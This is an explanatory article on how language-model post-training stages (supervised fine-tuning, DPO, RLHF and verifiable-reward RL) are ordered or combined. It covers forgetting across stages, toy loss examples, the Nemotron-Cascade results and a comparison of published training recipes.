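# Training Language Models on Demonstrations and Preferences: Separate Stages or Joint Optimization

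## What supervised and preference training do, and how one can undo the other

Developers turn a large language model into an assistant in two phases. In pretraining, a network that starts with random weights learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over trillions of tokens of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any document, but pretraining doesn't teach it to distinguish answers users want from answers they don't. Post-training is meant to teach that distinction. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to assign higher probability to example answers. Preference optimization then trains the model on pairs of answers to favor the chosen one over the rejected one. Many developers then add a reinforcement learning (RL) stage, in which the model writes its own answers and training reinforces those that score well.

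Developers mostly run these stages one after another, according to a survey by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*. Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights and changes them to suit its own objective, so a later stage can damage what the model learned in an earlier one. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and whether training on both objectives together would avoid it.

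### The stages and their losses

Most current pipelines build on the pattern that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set with OpenAI's InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations of good answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts paired with such demonstrations. The contractors then ranked model outputs on another 33,000 prompts, and the team used those rankings to guide the later training.

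The supervised step minimizes the average negative log-probability of the demonstrated answers:

SFT loss = −average of log π(y | x)

Here x is a prompt, y the example answer, and π(y | x) the probability that the model assigns to that answer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) writes the gradient of every post-training method in one form: the direction in weight space that makes a token more probable, multiplied by a coefficient. For SFT the coefficient is 1 on every token. Training therefore raises the probability of whatever the demonstrators wrote, whether good or clumsy, and other answers become less likely only because probabilities must sum to one.

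Comparisons carry information that demonstrations lack, and people often find it easier to judge two answers than to write an expert one. The standard way to use them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a single score r, under the assumption (the Bradley–Terry model) that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Then they train the language model to maximize

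average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model π₀, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model. This penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety in the answers. A larger β penalizes drift more heavily. For this step, InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an RL algorithm that requires four networks in memory at once and fresh samples from the model throughout training.

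Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and the sampling. The penalized objective above has a known best solution:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

That is the reference model with each answer reweighted by its reward, and Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for r expresses the reward through the ratio of the two models' probabilities, plus a term in Z(x). Two answers to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

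DPO loss = −average of log σ( β · log[π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β · log[π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

with y⁺ the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one. The training needs only the pairs and the frozen reference model.

At the start, the trained model is identical to the reference, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio of the chosen answer is +1, which makes it about 2.7 times as probable as under the reference, and that of the rejected answer is −1. With β = 0.1, the loss is −log σ(0.1 × (1 − (−1))) = −log σ(0.2) = −log 0.550 = 0.598. The odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one have grown more than sevenfold, but the loss has fallen by only 14 percent. With β = 1, the same shift would have reduced the loss to 0.127. A small β therefore leaves a strong incentive to keep moving away from the reference.

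The loss also depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one give the same loss, 0.598, as +1 and −1, even though the chosen answer is less probable than under the reference model. The DPO loss can therefore fall while the SFT loss on the same chosen answers rises.

If an SFT model exists, developers use it as both the starting point and the reference model for preference training. If none exists, Rafailov and colleagues recommend making a reference model by supervised training on the chosen answers, so both cases include a supervised step.

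The RL stage has changed most since InstructGPT. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) replaced the reward model in their final stage with an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a math problem is correct, and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to one prompt and credits each with its score minus the group average. If right answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and two of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25 before any rescaling. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the update is zero. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a critical failure of the method. It is one reason to do supervised training first, so that the model can get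 some answers right when RL begins.

### Forgetting and the alignment tax

In this literature, forgetting means a measured drop, after a later training stage, in something an earlier stage taught. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) gives a small, clear example. After SFT, the chatbot answered "who are you?" with its name, ChatGLM. After RLHF, it called itself "an AI assistant", though no one had intended to remove the name. The developers suspected that the two stages' data differed or that the reward model could not detect such a fine detail. They proposed keeping a supervised loss alongside the reward during RLHF to preserve such details.

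RLHF can also weaken skills learned in pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues found that their RLHF models did worse than GPT-3 on reading comprehension (the SQuAD and DROP tests), commonsense sentence completion and translation from French. They called this an "alignment tax", meaning a loss of ability that comes with better behavior. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked such losses while training a 3-billion-parameter model that had already had supervised instruction tuning. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while commonsense question answering improved at first and then declined.

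Both studies used models that are now old. Later measurements, which count forgetting differently, find milder effects. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) argues that average scores hide forgetting, since a model can lose ten facts, gain ten others and show no change. It instead counts the questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and incorrectly after it. Most such tests are multiple choice, so it subtracts the flips that guessing would produce. Otherwise, two models guessing at random on yes/no questions would show "forgetting" on a quarter of them. Across almost 30 combinations of model and training, the paper found low to moderate forgetting, with the worst losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. It also cautions that when a model answers wrongly after training, the knowledge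 may still be in the weights even though the same prompt no longer draws it out.

DPO lowered the math score of the largest Tülu 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, but raised its chat and average scores. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the model scored 63.4 after SFT, 59.9 after DPO and 67.3 after an RL stage that trained on mathematics. Over the DPO stage, its win rate on a chat test (the share of prompts on which a judge model preferred its answer to a baseline's) rose from 30.4 to 49.8 percent, and its average over the whole non-safety suite rose from 76.3 to 79.0.

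Some evidence suggests that supervised stages overwrite more than RL stages do, but the question is unsettled. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) reports that SFT moved the weights much further than RL did, in every layer, and proposes that this is why SFT after RL wipes out what RL taught. This is indirect evidence, though, since weights can move a long way in directions that don't affect earlier answers. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise describes RL updates as more local and targeted. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason based on a simplified model, in which RL strengthens every valid strategy the base model already had, while SFT strengthens only those that appear in the demonstrations. It also reports an exception, a Qwen3 model that did better after SFT than its RL counterparts on a hard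 science test, and attributes this to demonstrations from a closely related teacher model. Harmon and colleagues, who studied finished reasoning models, saw so little difference between SFT and RL in this respect that they pooled the two.

### Two losses at once

Suppose a developer cares about both the demonstrations and the preferences. The obvious move is to minimize a weighted sum. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, write it as

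mixed loss = λ · (DPO loss) + (1 − λ) · (SFT loss)

with λ between 0 and 1, so that in their convention a larger λ favors preferences. (λ sets the balance between the two losses, while β acts inside the DPO loss.) Sequential training fits the same formula: the developer holds λ at 0 for the whole supervised stage, then switches it to 1. During the DPO stage, a rise in the SFT loss costs nothing.

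Each λ strictly between 0 and 1 gives a model that cannot improve on one loss without getting worse on the other. The set of all such models is the Pareto front. If a model on the front has lost some supervised skill, it has gained preference performance in exchange, and no method could have kept more of the skill at that level of preference performance. The argument against sequential training is that it produces a model off the front, which has lost skill it could have kept without doing worse on preferences.

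### A model with two weights

A model with two weights, a and b, shows how one stage can undo the other. The supervised objective is loss A = (a − 1)², and the preference objective is loss B = (a + b)². Both losses are zero at a = 1, b = −1, so one model can satisfy both objectives. Training starts from (0, 0) and runs each stage until its loss reaches zero.

| Point in training | a | b | Loss A | Loss B |
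|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After B | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| After A again | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| After B again | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Joint training on A + B | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The damage happens in the step to (0.5, −0.5). Loss B depends only on the sum a + b, which training has to bring from 1 down to 0. Lowering b alone by 1 would have achieved this without changing loss A. But loss B has the same slope in both weights, so gradient descent lowers each by 0.5, which moves a off the value that stage A had found. Loss B is equally low wherever a + b = 0, but the sum of the two losses has a single minimum, at (1, −1).

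Each further round of A then B cuts the remaining loss A to a quarter of its previous value, leaving 0.0156 after a third round. The weights gradually move toward the joint solution, even though each stage trains on only one loss. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, proved a general version for linear models with many weights. Training to convergence on a new task moves the weights to the nearest point that solves it. If some setting of the weights solves every task, each move leaves them no further from that setting, and cycling through the tasks drives forgetting to zero.

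They also found that forgetting depends on the angle between the two tasks. After a single pass, it is worst at intermediate angles, because tasks that depend on unrelated directions do not interfere and nearly identical tasks have nearly the same requirements. The toy losses are at 45 degrees, the worst case for two weights. After many repetitions, nearly aligned tasks are instead the slowest to reconcile.

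Fernando and colleagues drew a similar picture with the real losses, in a two-weight model with one preference pair and one demonstration. Running DPO and then SFT did not reach a region of weight space that was good for both losses. They also prove that for some datasets the gap between sequential training and a good solution for both losses never closes, however long each stage runs.

The toy example favors joint training in one respect, because its two losses share a solution. Real losses may not. Demonstrations might teach long, thorough answers while the raters who produced the preference pairs liked short ones. Suppose we replace loss B with (a + 1)². Loss A is now lowest at a = 1 and loss B at a = −1, and every value between them is on the Pareto front. The mixed loss with equal weights settles at 0, where both losses are 1. Training on A and then B ends at −1, where loss A is 4. This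 result is lopsided but still on the front, and it is the right one if the later objective was meant to override the earlier one. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) makes a related point about theory: much of the mathematics of forgetting assumes a shared solution, which excludes the cases where forgetting is desirable. Repeatedly cycling through conflicting tasks can still balance them. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification* (Jung, Cho and Yun, 2025) showed that a linear classifier trained in a cycle, for a fixed number of steps per task, converges to the minimum of the joint loss even when no classifier satisfies every task.

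The toy example also omits a reference model, and adding one helps sequential training. DPO and RLHF both restrain drift from the SFT model, and a penalty on distance from the weights that stage A produced crudely imitates this restraint. With a penalty of twice the squared distance from (1, 0), stage B stops at (0.75, −0.25), where loss A is 0.0625 and loss B is 0.25. This preserves most of what stage A taught but leaves stage B half done. Stage B cannot reach (1, −1) at any penalty strength, because the penalty restrains all changes equally, whether or not they would raise loss A.

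In practice, the penalty for moving away from a reference model applies to answer probabilities, which are a better target than distance between weights, but it covers only the prompts in the preference data. Fernando and colleagues argue that this allows forgetting, since the demonstrations cover other prompts. InstructGPT provides the best direct test. When Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty β, the reward fell significantly and the lost scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered. Mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the RL stage reversed the losses on both tests with very little reduction in reward. At least for skills from pretraining in a 2022 model, data from the earlier stage preserved them with less loss of reward than a larger penalty did.

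### Four approaches and three questions

Researchers have responded to this problem in four ways. Many run the stages one after the other and rely on the reference model and well-chosen data to limit the damage. Others combine the supervised and preference terms in one loss and start directly from the pretrained model, as the single-stage method ORPO does. Fernando and colleagues keep the two losses separate but mix them or alternate between them in a single run. A fourth approach trains separate copies of the model in parallel and combines them afterward, either by merging their weights or by on-policy distillation, which trains a student on its own outputs to match the token probabilities of one or more teacher models.

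These approaches differ on three factual questions. The first is whether preference training needs a supervised start, since single-stage methods make sense only if it does not. The second is whether later stages erase enough of the earlier ones, in models of realistic size, to justify the extra trouble of joint or parallel training. The third is whether the order of the stages changes the final model. In the toy example, it does. Starting from (0, 0), training on B first changes nothing, because loss B is already zero there. Training on A afterward ends at (1, 0) with loss B at 1, which is four times the final loss A in the opposite order.

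## The case for separate stages in sequence

The usual sequence goes back to InstructGPT, which used supervised fine-tuning, then a reward model, then PPO, with each step producing something the next one needed. Ouyang and colleagues adapted the design from earlier work on summarization and ran PPO on a separate set of 31,000 prompts, which needed no human labels.

The supervised model was the starting point and reference for RL. The reward model also began as a supervised model, with its final layer replaced by a single-score output. Supervised models wrote most of the answers that the contractors ranked. Customers rarely sent instructions to the regular GPT-3, so contractors wrote the first prompts. Most later prompts also depended on the supervised stage, because they came from customers trying an early InstructGPT model trained only on demonstrations.

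Part of this dependence came from how data was collected in 2022. A developer can now download rankings of other models' answers and doesn't need a supervised model to write the answers. Ouyang and colleagues also noted that steps 2 and 3 can be repeated, with new comparisons collected from the latest model each time, so they did not see the order as strictly one-way.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the supervised model of the same size about 73 percent of the time. This is evidence that preference training after SFT helps, but not that a joint run would have done worse.

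### Why imitation comes first

Supervised training takes little computation. For the largest InstructGPT model, it took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations per second), compared with 60 for the RL step and 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining. Supervised training corrects the model on every token of a demonstration, whereas in RL the model has to write a whole answer to get one score.

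Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives this difference as the main reason to run SFT first, then preference tuning, then RL. The book reports on training runs that used a handful of GPUs. In Verma's terms, SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste and RL teaches judgment. The stages run from the cheapest and most stable to the most expensive and fragile, so a developer should get as much as possible out of each before starting the next. Verma calls the order "economics, not dogma". In one of Verma's supervised runs, the loss fell from 1.286 to 0.307 in 313 steps without incident, while much of the book is about RL runs that collapsed.

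Verma also argues that RL may stall without a supervised start, because GRPO learns nothing when every attempt fails. In Verma's first RL run, the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the model couldn't yet attempt the task. Later, a search agent wrote queries so malformed that every attempt failed the format check. After a short supervised pass over a few hundred good examples, some attempts passed, and RL could begin to learn with the same reward function. Verma warns that the failure is easy to miss, because a flat reward looks much like stable training.

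This is a good argument for some competence before RL, but that is a weaker requirement than a full supervised stage. Verma starts from models that already follow instructions, and advises skipping the extra supervised pass if a model's attempts at the task include both successes and failures. Partial credit can also raise the reward above zero. The argument gives no reason to drop the supervised loss once RL begins, and it doesn't apply to DPO, which needs no samples from the model.

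Verma's case for preference tuning, the middle stage, is weaker than for the other two. Preference tuning is useful when quality is a matter of taste and no program can check it. When a program can, Verma usually skips this stage and goes straight to RL. Only a web agent that dealt with users went through all three stages.

Lambert, the first author of *Tülu 3*, takes a similar view of SFT and RL in *Q&A 3*, a set of answers for an online course. Lambert describes SFT as the compute-efficient foundation from which a model learns much more through RL. RL also lowers the probability of the model's own bad answers, which SFT cannot do directly. But Lambert adds that developers can make great models with mostly SFT, so the later stages may matter less than the standard pipeline suggests.

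The need for a reference model is a reason to put SFT before DPO or RLHF, but much less of a reason to put it before RL on math or code. The KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the reference, guards against flaws in a learned reward model. Automatic answer checks are harder to exploit, and many developers now drop the penalty when they train on them.

### What separate stages let a developer control

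Each stage can have its own data, learning rate, answer length and stopping point, and each ends with a saved model. If a DPO run damages the model, the developer can return to the SFT weights and change only the DPO settings. A joint run also saves its weights along the way, but when a score drops, the cause could be either objective or the balance between them.

The stages are less independent than this suggests. Ouyang and colleagues found that their supervised models began to overfit after one pass through the data, judging by the loss on held-out demonstrations. They trained for 16 passes anyway, because the extra training improved both reward-model scores and human ratings, and they picked the final supervised model by its reward-model score instead of its held-out loss.

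For RL, separate stages also have an engineering advantage, because slow domains hold up quick ones in a mixed batch. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports that 400 steps of RL took 6,404 GPU hours on coding and 1,141 on science, with the same batch size and number of samples per prompt. This problem barely exists for SFT and DPO, which train on finished text.

Even so, the wait need not be prohibitive. In the same experiments, one joint run over five domains used 58 percent of the GPU hours of five separate runs that the researchers then combined, and reached comparable scores. The separate runs went in parallel, so this is not a direct test against a sequence. Each stage in a sequence starts from a model that earlier stages have improved, so it may need fewer steps.

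### Nemotron-Cascade: reinforcement learning one domain at a time

The fullest defense of staging concerns the RL part of the pipeline. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, trained models at NVIDIA with 8 and 14 billion parameters, starting from Qwen3 base models. After SFT, mostly on answers that DeepSeek models had written, they ran five RL stages in a row, which they call Cascade RL. Every stage used GRPO with one update per batch of fresh samples and no KL penalty. The 8-billion-parameter "unified" model, which can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning, went through these stages:

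| Stage | What scores the answers | Longest answer, in tokens | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Reward model with 72 billion parameters | 12K | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Instruction following | Program that checks rules such as word limits | 8K | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Math | Match with the known answer | 24K, then 32K, then 40K | 2 to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Code | Passing every test case | 44K to 48K | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Software engineering | Similarity to a human programmer's fix | 16K | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

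The math stage shows why the team wanted separate settings. After SFT, the models rambled, and 15 to 20 percent of their answers on AIME, a high-school math competition, hit a 32K-token limit before finishing. The team first trained with a 24K limit to shorten the reasoning, then raised the limit in two steps to allow longer reasoning on hard problems. In the last step, accuracy on the hardest AIME problems rose from about 30 percent to about 40 percent. A mixed run could give each domain its own limit, but adjusting the math limit based on progress in math alone would be awkward.

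Wang and colleagues offer four reasons why a model forgets less across RL stages than across supervised ones:

1. The model generates its own training data. If an old behavior still earns reward, it keeps turning up in the samples and training keeps reinforcing it. In SFT, the old examples vanish unless the developer replays them.
2. RL rewards outcomes and doesn't demand particular tokens, so an old way of answering can survive as long as it works.
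3. The rewards mostly agree. Less rambling and fewer invented facts help in chat, math and code alike. They expect forgetting where two rewards conflict sharply on similar prompts.
4. They kept the prompts of different stages apart and moved from general domains to specialized ones, so that generic behavior would not overwrite specialized skills.

The first reason is incomplete because the model practices only on code prompts during the code stage. It gets no more practice at skills those prompts never require, such as writing in a sympathetic tone, than it would in SFT on code. The third reason is sound, but it supports joint training equally well, because rewards that agree across stages would also agree within a batch. Only the fourth reason supports a particular sequence.

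Readers can check the claim directly against the unified model's scores after each stage. ArenaHard uses another model to judge chat responses, IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, LiveCodeBench uses recent programming-contest problems, and SWE-bench Verified uses real bug reports.

| After stage | ArenaHard | IFEval | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
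| SFT | 70.0 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 | 26.1 |
| RLHF | 90.1 | 50.1 | 75.0 | 67.2 | 28.2 |
| Instruction following | 88.0 | 90.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 | 28.3 |
| Math | 87.0 | 92.1 | 81.9 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| Code | 87.8 | 90.7 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 31.6 |
| Software engineering | 87.9 | 90.2 | 80.1 | 71.1 | 37.2 |

Most of the table supports the paper's position. Later stages lowered scores on earlier skills by a point or two, which the paper attributes largely to normal variation between evaluations, and some stages helped domains they did not train on. RLHF raised the LiveCodeBench score by more than 10 points with no programming-contest prompts in its data, apparently because it made the reasoning shorter and less repetitive. The math stage also took far fewer steps when it started from an RLHF model than when it started from the SFT model. This is the best evidence in the paper for putting preference training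 before RL on checkable tasks.

The large exception is instruction following, where scores fell about 20 points during RLHF. The 14-billion-parameter model's score also fell, from 69.8 to 56.2. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to prompts that resembled those in IFEval and a reward model that scored pleasing answers above strictly obedient ones. This fits their third reason, because the rewards conflict on similar prompts. The next stage raised scores above their level before RLHF, but it did so by training instruction following again.

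The next stage also caused a conflict. A program that only checks a word limit gives full marks to a terrible summary of the right length, and in early experiments this reward undid some of the gains from RLHF. For the unified model, the stage ran only in the mode without long reasoning, which limited the damage. The models that always reason were trained on a single reward that combined the two objectives. An answer that breaks the instruction gets 0, and an answer that follows it gets 1 plus σ(s), where s is its score from the reward model relative to the other answers in its group. An answer of average quality that follows the instruction therefore earns 1.5, and one that is a standard deviation better earns about 1.73. Even with this reward, the ArenaHard score fell by about 3 points. For these models, the strongest advocates of separate stages responded to a conflict between two stages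 by training on both objectives at once.

They also found that putting instruction following before RLHF gave "much worse results", and that leaving math prompts in the RLHF data lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2 percent.

The finished models did well for their size. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 80.1 on AIME 2025, against 67.3 for the Qwen3 model of that size. The larger model scored 74.6 on LiveCodeBench v6, slightly above the 73.3 of DeepSeek-R1-0528, a 671-billion-parameter model that generated much of the larger model's supervised data. The larger model also reached a silver-medal score at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, with up to 50 rounds of attempts per problem. It trailed DeepSeek-R1-0528 on general knowledge and science, and the smaller model was worse than Qwen3 at calling software tools. These results show that a long sequence of stages can produce a strong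 model, but they don't isolate the effect of staging, because the other models differed in training data and in many other ways. A fair test would need a joint run that used the same data and started from the same SFT weights.

### Does the protection against forgetting hold up?

*RL's Razor* (2025) independently supports the idea that a model keeps more of its old skills when it trains on its own samples. On a science question-answering task, it compared GRPO and a simpler RL method, which both train on the model's own samples, with SFT and SimPO, which train on fixed data. SimPO is a preference loss that resembles DPO but has no reference model. At equal performance on the new task, the RL-trained models had a much smaller KL divergence from the starting model, and that divergence predicted how much a model forgot.

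This supports staged RL more than the classic SFT-then-DPO pipeline, because the protection comes from sampling and ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs. DPO's reference model may keep the trained model closer to its starting point than SimPO does, but through a different mechanism with its own limits. The protection isn't guaranteed in theory either. In simulations with simple bell curves, *Retaining by Doing* found that SFT can forget less than RL when the starting distribution has a single peak. RL did better when it had several peaks, which is arguably closer to a language model that can answer in many ways.

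Direct tests of sequential RL disagree. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents on five environments in a row. They forgot little and performed comparably to agents trained on all five together. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) found that RL on a second domain typically lowered performance on the first, and that the first stage could limit what the model gained from the second, an effect it calls rigidity. One of its sequences put math before chat, which resembles the order that Wang and colleagues tried early on and dropped. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that training on three domains in the wrong order could hurt performance on all three. Resistance to forgetting seems to depend heavily on the domains and their order, and a developer may have to run several sequences to find a good one. A joint run avoids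 that search but needs a good mixture of data.

Joint RL also has problems. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, *One Step, One Lead* (2026) found that GRPO on a mixture of four domains did clearly worse than separate runs in math, chat and instruction following, and slightly worse in code. *To Mix or To Merge* saw little interference in a model of the same size, but its five domains did not include chat, where the reward conflicts most with strict checks. Separate runs that each start from the same model can show interference between domains, but that supports training specialists in parallel as much as training one model in stages.

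In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) moved toward a mixture of separate stages and joint training. They trained a larger model than the first Nemotron-Cascade, with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for any one token. They put instruction following before RLHF, the order that had failed for the first model. RLHF with their new reward model, a language model that writes out its judgments, hardly affected instruction following, so it could come later and repair the damage to chat. They write that the best order is "not a universal constant". They also trained three domains together (multiple-choice science, tool use and structured output) because these took similar time to check and did not harm one another.

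Yang and colleagues concede that even a well-designed sequence doesn't fully prevent skills from drifting as the number of domains grows, and they added a distillation stage to recover the losses. They used the original SFT model as the teacher for math, which suggests that their first RL stages had not improved on it in that domain.

In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) agree with the cascade's advocates that mixing math, code and agent training in one RL run eventually makes the skills trade off against each other, but they don't conclude that developers should train one skill after another. Lambert calls Nemotron-Cascade "a fun paper" that the field has not accepted as state of the art, and describes industry pipelines as having many stages that fork and merge.

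## How published training recipes order their stages

Nearly all published recipes start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but they differ in much of what follows. Some run preference optimization right after SFT, some run it after reinforcement learning (RL), and some have no separate preference stage. Several recent recipes also include a stage meant to restore skills that earlier stages damaged.

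The recipes compared here come from the developers' own accounts. The three earliest are *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024), on Meta's Llama 3; Lambert and colleagues' account of Tülu 3, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2); and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on the first major reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The others, all from later in 2025, are Meta's announcement of Llama 4, Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2*, Ai2's *Olmo 3*, and *T-pro 2.0*, on a Russian-language model from the company T-Tech.

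Four recipes date from 2026. *GLM-5* comes from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, and *Jais 2* describes a family of Arabic-centered models. Nemotron-Cascade 2 comes from Yang and colleagues at NVIDIA. Xu, Turki and colleagues describe Apertus 1.5, a fully open family from Swiss institutions, in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*.

| Recipe | Stages in order, with data sizes where disclosed | Developers' reason | What they tested |
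|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Six rounds, each SFT then DPO, with new data every round | Simpler and more stable than RL | DPO against PPO |
| Tülu 3 | SFT, about 940,000 prompts; DPO, several hundred thousand pairs; RL with automatic checks, about 30,000 prompts | RL sharpens particular checkable skills | RL from the SFT model and from the DPO model |
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT, thousands of examples; RL; SFT, about 800,000 examples; RL | Early SFT makes the reasoning readable | RL with no SFT before it |
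| Llama 4 | Light SFT; online RL; light DPO | Too much SFT or DPO restricts exploration in RL | Nothing published |
| Qwen3 | Small SFT; reasoning RL; SFT on long reasoning and direct answers; general RL | A small first stage leaves RL more room | Scores before and after the last two stages |
| Kimi K2 | SFT; one joint RL stage | None for the order | Nothing on order |
| Olmo 3 | SFT; DPO; RL | DPO improves reasoning before RL | Scores after each stage |
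| *T-pro 2.0* | Midtraining on instructions, 40 billion tokens; SFT, about 500,000 examples; DPO on the model's own answers, 100,000 instructions | Fixes the model's own errors without the cost of online RL | Midtraining data, not order |
| *Jais 2* | Continued pretraining; SFT, over 20 million examples; DPO, over 200,000 pairs | SFT alone stopped improving instruction following | DPO settings, not order |
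| *GLM-5* | SFT; reasoning RL; agentic RL; general RL; distillation | The last stage recovers lost skills | Nothing on order |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2, Yang and colleagues | SFT, about 26 million examples; instruction-following RL; RL on three domains; distillation; RLHF; long-context RL; code RL; software-engineering RL | Limits interference between domains | Distillation against RL, not order |
| Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues | SFT, 3.7 million text examples plus images and audio; long-context SFT; RL, 349,300 prompts; DPO, about 246,000 prompts; self-distillation, 8,354 prompts (8B model only) | Later stages add chat quality and values | RL alone, DPO alone, and RL then DPO |

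The figure of 26 million for Nemotron-Cascade 2 is the sum of the categories that Yang and colleagues list. Example counts are a poor measure of how much training a stage involves. Apertus 1.5 has fewer than a tenth as many RL prompts as SFT text examples, but the smaller model generated about a million answers to those prompts.

### Rounds and alternation in the older recipes

Meta trained Llama 3 in rounds. Before each round, it collected new demonstrations and preference labels and sampled synthetic data from the latest model. This kept the DPO pairs close to what the model would write itself and partly addressed a weakness of DPO, which otherwise trains on a fixed set of pairs. Meta also tried PPO and reported that DPO needed less compute on large models and did better on instruction following.

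The recipe, one of the best-known examples of SFT followed by DPO, was less strictly sequential than its outline suggests. Grattafiori and colleagues added a supervised loss on the chosen answers to the DPO loss, with a weight of 0.2, because DPO alone can let the probability of those answers fall too far. They also merged models at each stage by averaging the weights from different runs.

Tülu 3 ran SFT, then DPO, then RL, and moved from broad data to narrow. SFT covered general chat, math, code, safety and more, while RL used only math problems and instructions that a program could check. This gave RL a chance to restore the math score that DPO had lowered in the largest model. Lambert and colleagues also started RL directly from the SFT model. This could reach rewards similar to those of a run from the DPO model, but the model drifted further from its starting point.

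DeepSeek-R1 looks like the clearest case of alternating stages, with SFT, RL, SFT and RL again. DeepSeek had first trained R1-Zero by running RL directly on the pretrained base. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek therefore began with SFT on a few thousand readable examples of long reasoning and then ran RL. It used the resulting model to write about 600,000 reasoning examples, added about 200,000 on tasks such as writing and translation, and ran SFT on the whole set. The final RL stage also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

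DeepSeek ran R1's second SFT stage on the pretrained base, not on the RL model, using the 800,000 examples. The skills from the first RL stage passed to the new model as text, so this stage had no RL-trained weights to overwrite. Which skills carried over depended on what the examples covered. R1 is therefore weak evidence that a model can alternate between supervised and RL updates without losing anything.

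Qwen3 returned to SFT after RL. Alibaba kept the first SFT stage small to teach basic reasoning patterns without limiting what the model could discover during RL. After RL on reasoning tasks, a second SFT stage taught the model to answer both with and without long reasoning. The team had the RL-trained model write the long-reasoning examples for this stage to preserve the gains from RL.

Alibaba reported that, despite this precaution, the 32-billion-parameter model got worse at AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench over the last two stages when long reasoning was switched on. The team suspected that training on a wider range of tasks had weakened the model's specialized ability, and accepted the loss in exchange for versatility. Because the two stages ran back to back, the comparison doesn't separate the effects of SFT and general RL.

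### Preference training before or after RL

In 2025, Meta and Ai2 published recipes that put RL and DPO in opposite orders. Meta's announcement of Llama 4 describes a light SFT stage, then online RL, then a light DPO stage. According to Meta, SFT and DPO can over-constrain a model, which limits its exploration during RL and makes it less accurate in reasoning, code and math. Meta used Llama models to judge the difficulty of its SFT data and removed more than half of it as too easy, and 95 percent for Behemoth, its largest model. During RL, it repeatedly used the current model to filter out easy prompts. DPO then addressed remaining problems with response quality.

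Meta's argument against a heavy DPO stage before RL is that it can over-constrain the model. A heavy DPO stage after RL could presumably also narrow what the model has learned from RL, which may be why Meta kept the final stage light. Meta published no comparison of stage orders, and it disclosed the share of data it removed but not how much remained.

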